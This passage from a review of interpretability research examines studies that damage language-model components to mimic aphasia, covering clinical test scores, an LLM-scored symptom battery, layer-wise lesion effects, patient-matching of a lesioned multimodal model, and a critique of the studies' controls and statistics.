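The same team added random lesions and a clinical test in a later study, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They used OLMoE and OLMo, a related model without experts, in which they treated units of the feed-forward blocks as the parts. They trained copies of each model on 313 samples of speech from people with Broca's aphasia or 63 from people with Wernicke's aphasia, and scored every part by

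score = sum over the part's weights and all training steps of |gradient × weight|

The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to a weight. A part scores highly if it has large weights that strongly affect how well the model imitates the patients. Wang, Zheng and colleagues then damaged the top 0.5% to 2% of parts for each type. In OLMoE, 2% is about 20 experts.

The lesioned models were tested on the items of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test, that could be presented as text. The battery combines scores for spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming into an Aphasia Quotient from 0 to 100, and a quotient below 93.8 indicates aphasia. Larger lesions lowered the quotient more, and lesioning the chosen parts lowered it more than lesioning the same number of random parts.

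The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so a loss of little more than one point would class either as aphasic. The quotient also measures how severe an impairment is, not its type. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced similar scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score more, but this does not mean the result resembles Wernicke's aphasia.

The evidence that the lesions produce distinct types of aphasia comes mainly from sample answers. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with the Broca lesion answered only "Yes", while OLMo with the Wernicke lesion answered "You are not an AI model." Wang, Zheng and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell the two types apart. It assigned 80% to 95% of the models' outputs to the intended type, but these models were the copies trained on patients' speech, not the lesioned ones.

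The random lesions show that the score finds parts that matter, but those parts may matter for any kind of text. An expert that runs on many tokens can get a high score whatever the training data. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which damaging a few critical neurons reduced a model's output to repetitive noise. A better control would choose parts in the same way, but using speech from people without aphasia. If damaging those parts had the same effects, the original parts would have no special connection with aphasia.

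### A symptom test for text

Standard aphasia tests include pictures, spoken instructions and judgements of how a patient sounds. *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2025) adapts a short clinical test for language models, and was developed with speech-language pathologists. The model has to answer open questions such as "Tell me about your first job", pick a word from six options, answer yes-or-no questions and repeat words and sentences exactly. For the open questions, a scorer marks 19 symptoms as present or absent, including trouble finding words, invented words and missing function words such as "the". The battery doesn't assign a type of aphasia, because the types may not be meaningful for a system without a brain.

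The scorer is another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. To check it, five speech-language pathologists rated 561 texts, of which 306 came from people with aphasia and 255 from lesioned models. Two or three of them rated the same text in 82 cases. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters agree on 80% of texts but would agree on 72% by chance, κ is (0.80 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72) = 0.29. Weighting each symptom by its frequency gave a κ of 0.286 between the experts and 0.255 between Gemini and the experts' majority verdict.

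By this measure, Gemini did almost as well as an expert, but the experts agreed only modestly with each other. A simple average over the symptoms is misleading. It gives Gemini 0.794 and the experts 0.061, mainly because Gemini got a perfect score for never reporting symptoms that never occurred.

### What lesions usually do

Most of the lesions described so far targeted parts that the researchers expected to produce aphasia when damaged. In the 2026 study, Roll and colleagues instead lesioned every layer of five models with about one billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each layer has four weight matrices in attention (query, key, value and output) and three in the feed-forward block (gate, up and down). For each lesion, they chose one matrix and set each of its weights to zero with a probability of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They collected 112,426 outputs, or 44,527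 after removing duplicates, and compared them with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of transcribed speech. The AphasiaBank texts comprised 1,000 for each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia. Gemini scored all the texts for the same symptoms.

Every symptom appeared in some lesioned model, but the models' symptoms differed greatly from the patients'. Gemini detected trouble finding words in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the models' outputs. Repetition loops, in which the same words keep recurring, appeared in 10.9% of the human texts and 43.4% of the outputs.

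The table gives the average rate of the symptoms in each category for 3,055 human narratives and for the models' answers to open questions.

| Symptoms | Human narratives | Lesioned models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Grammar | 17.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Fluency | 15.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Sound | 4.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Repetition loops, stock phrases and going off topic | 14.2% | 33.4% | 32.3% |

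The last column shows that, on average, the lesioned models had barely more symptoms than the intact ones, so most of the difference between models and patients existed before any damage. One reason is that Roll and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next token, which encourages repetition. The averages also include many lesions that did almost nothing, although severe lesions could have dramatic effects. After one total lesion of a gate matrix, the model wrote little but "the". It would be fairer to compare the change from intact to lesioned models with the difference between people with and without aphasia.

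Patients' symptoms also tend to occur together, which is why clinicians recognise types of aphasia. In the texts that the pathologists rated, 33 pairs of symptoms had at least a modest tendency to occur together in patients, but only three did in lesioned models. Of the 306 patient texts, 50 fitted a template for one of the classic types, but none of the 255 model texts did. This evidence is stronger than the symptom rates because it doesn't depend on Gemini.

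Roll and colleagues still found some resemblances when they compared how each human group and each lesioned matrix departed from its own average, on a scale where 1 means the same pattern. Broca's aphasia was most similar to gate lesions (0.67) and Wernicke's aphasia to up lesions (0.59), but neither result remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Some lesion will always be the closest match to a given group, and even people without aphasia had a similarity of 0.70 to key lesions.

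### Attention, feed-forward blocks and depth

The lesions do reveal some differences between parts of the models. Roll and colleagues represented each kind of lesion by its symptom rates and calculated

distance = √(sum over symptoms of the squared difference in rates)

If two lesions differ by 3 percentage points on one symptom and 2 on another, the distance between them is √13, or about 3.6 points. Attention and feed-forward lesions were 3.73 points apart (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 5.66), farther than the groups in any other division of the seven matrices into three and four. When the lesions removed whole matrices, the distance rose to 8.05 points. By Gemini's scoring, feed-forward damage made answers vaguer and more formulaic, while attention damage affected sound and fluency more.

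But the difference is small, about the same as the change in symptoms from one level of damage to the next (typically 3.68 points). Given the symptom rates for one lesion in a model it had not been trained on, a classifier correctly identified whether the lesion was in attention or a feed-forward block only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a smaller check with 75% damage, changing which weights were removed from the same matrix shifted the symptoms by 13.5 points on average, compared with 17.3 for switching from the key matrix to a feed-forward one.

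The symptoms that distinguish the two kinds of lesion also depend on the scorer. On the same outputs, the distance between key and feed-forward lesions was 9.2 points using Gemini's scores and 9.9 using those of a second model, Gemma 4 E2B, but the patterns of differences tended to run in opposite directions (similarity −0.38). Scores from a third model, Qwen, agreed with Gemini's barely more than chance would predict (κ = 0.026). Statistics that need no scorer, such as the share of repeated words, also distinguished the two kinds of lesion. The evidence therefore supports some difference between attention and feed-forward damage, but not any particular clinical description of it.

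The effects of damage also depended on its depth in the model. Grammar symptoms, such as missing function words, were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and several meaning symptoms were most common after damage to the first half. Symptoms of sound and fluency peaked about 60% of the way through, though these peaks are less certain because the symptoms were rare. Damage more than about 70% of the way through had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues suggest that the most essential processing may happen early, with later layers handling the details of wording.

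The effects were much fainter in a larger model, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters. Damaging any single tested layer produced no detectable symptoms, and a difference reappeared only after damage to several layers at once. Removing 25% of the gate weights in those layers produced repetition loops in 41% of answers, while removing the same share of the key weights produced them in 2%.

### Matching individual patients

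Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, reached a more favourable conclusion by trying to match individual patients. They used the results of 278 people with aphasia after a stroke, who had each named 175 pictures. A classifier sorted the model's answers into the seven categories that clinicians use. For a picture of a butterfly, for example, the categories are:

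| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | butterfly |
| Semantic (related meaning) | moth |
| Formal (similar sound) | buttercup |
| Mixed (related meaning and similar sound) | dragonfly |
| Unrelated | table |
| Invented word | flitterfly |
| No answer | |

The model was LLaVA 1.6, which combines an image-processing network with a 40-layer language model. Yang and colleagues damaged one layer of the language model at a time and left the image-processing network intact. They chose between 10% and 100% of the layer's 5,120 units and multiplied each associated weight by 1 + ε, where ε is a random number with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. Even at a standard deviation of 1.1, the noise reverses the sign of about 18% of these weights. They tried 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise level, each with 50 random draws, and tested the model on the 158 pictures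 it could name when intact.

The model matched a patient in a category if its number of answers in that category was close enough to the patient's. Yang and colleagues based this tolerance on how much other patients' results varied when they took the test twice. With the best combination and the best random draw, the model matched 97.8% of patients in at least six of the seven categories and 79.5% in all seven.

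These figures come from choosing the best of 200,000 damaged models for each patient. The share of patients matched in at least six categories falls to 55.8% if we keep each patient's best combination but take the median over its 50 random draws. A single combination chosen at random matched 13.4% of patients, and the best of five random combinations matched 34.9%.

The tolerances are also wide. For invented words, the tolerance was about 23 answers, while the average patient produced 14, so a model that invented no words could still match such a patient on this category.

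Yang and colleagues compared the model's real results with artificial ones to test whether the model also reproduced the way categories combine. The real results matched 34.9% of patients in at least six categories, compared with 25.8% for the best of five artificial results. The real results had no advantage when the threshold was lowered to five categories. It is unclear what the difference at six reflects, because the main paper describes the artificial results as having no correlations between categories, while its supplement describes them as preserving those correlations.

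The main exception was formal errors, in which a patient says a real word that only sounds like the right one. Yang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the patients made more of these than of other errors, and that formal errors averaged 38% of these patients' answers. In the model, formal errors peaked at about 8%, when half the units in the most susceptible layer were damaged. Damage often produced strings that sounded like the target but were not words. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model cannot easily find real words by their sound. The model matched six patients in fewer than six categories, and four of those patients mainly made formal errors. The true mismatch is probably wider, because the model can match a patient in six categories even if formal errors are the one category that does not fit.

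### Why a match does not locate the damage

Yang and colleagues also checked whether it mattered which units they damaged within a layer. They ranked the units by how strongly picture naming engaged them, much as functional localisers do, and damaged the top-ranked ones instead of random ones. Using the median over 20 random draws, they matched 58.3% of patients in at least six categories with the top-ranked units and 59.4% with random ones. The same combination of layer, share and noise was best for 95% of patients either way.

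Many of the lesions covered most of a layer, which weakens this control. A random set of 70% of a layer's units will on average contain 70% of the top-ranked ones, and at 100% the two sets are identical. Comparing only lesions of 10% or 20% would test the choice of units much better.

There is more direct evidence that a patient's errors do not reveal the location of the damage. For one patient, noise in 10% of the units in layer 10 and stronger noise in 30% of the units in layer 34 both reproduced the errors within the tolerance. For each of six example patients, two ways of choosing the best lesion selected different layers. Location still affects the errors on average, since accuracy was 20% after damage to the first layer and 72% after damage to the last. But damage in very different locations can produce the same pattern of errors if the amount of damage also differs.

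To infer a location from behaviour, a researcher needs to know how often damage elsewhere produces the same behaviour:

odds of A over B after a match = odds before × (chance of a match with damage at A / chance of a match with damage at B)

Suppose damage at A reproduces a patient's errors in 30% of random draws and damage at B does so in 25%. If A and B seemed equally likely beforehand, a match after damage at A raises the odds of A over B only from 1 to 1.2. The match would be informative only if damage at B rarely produced one. The same applies to the claims about Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. Repetitive or empty answers after damage to chosen experts are weak evidence about those experts if damage to many others has the same effect.

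Yang and colleagues accept that matching outputs do not imply matching mechanisms, and they do not claim that their lesions correspond to patients' injuries. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Roll and colleagues, who studied what lesions usually do instead of searching for one that fits. The tasks also differ, and a one-word answer leaves little room for repetition loops, which were among the largest differences between lesioned models and patients.

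The shortage of formal errors is more informative than the matches, because interpreting it does not require knowing which lesion corresponds to which injury. Yang and colleagues damaged every layer of the language model at many levels of severity, and the model still made far fewer formal errors than the patients who make them most often. This is evidence that this model and people retrieve words differently, although another model or another form of damage might produce more of these errors.
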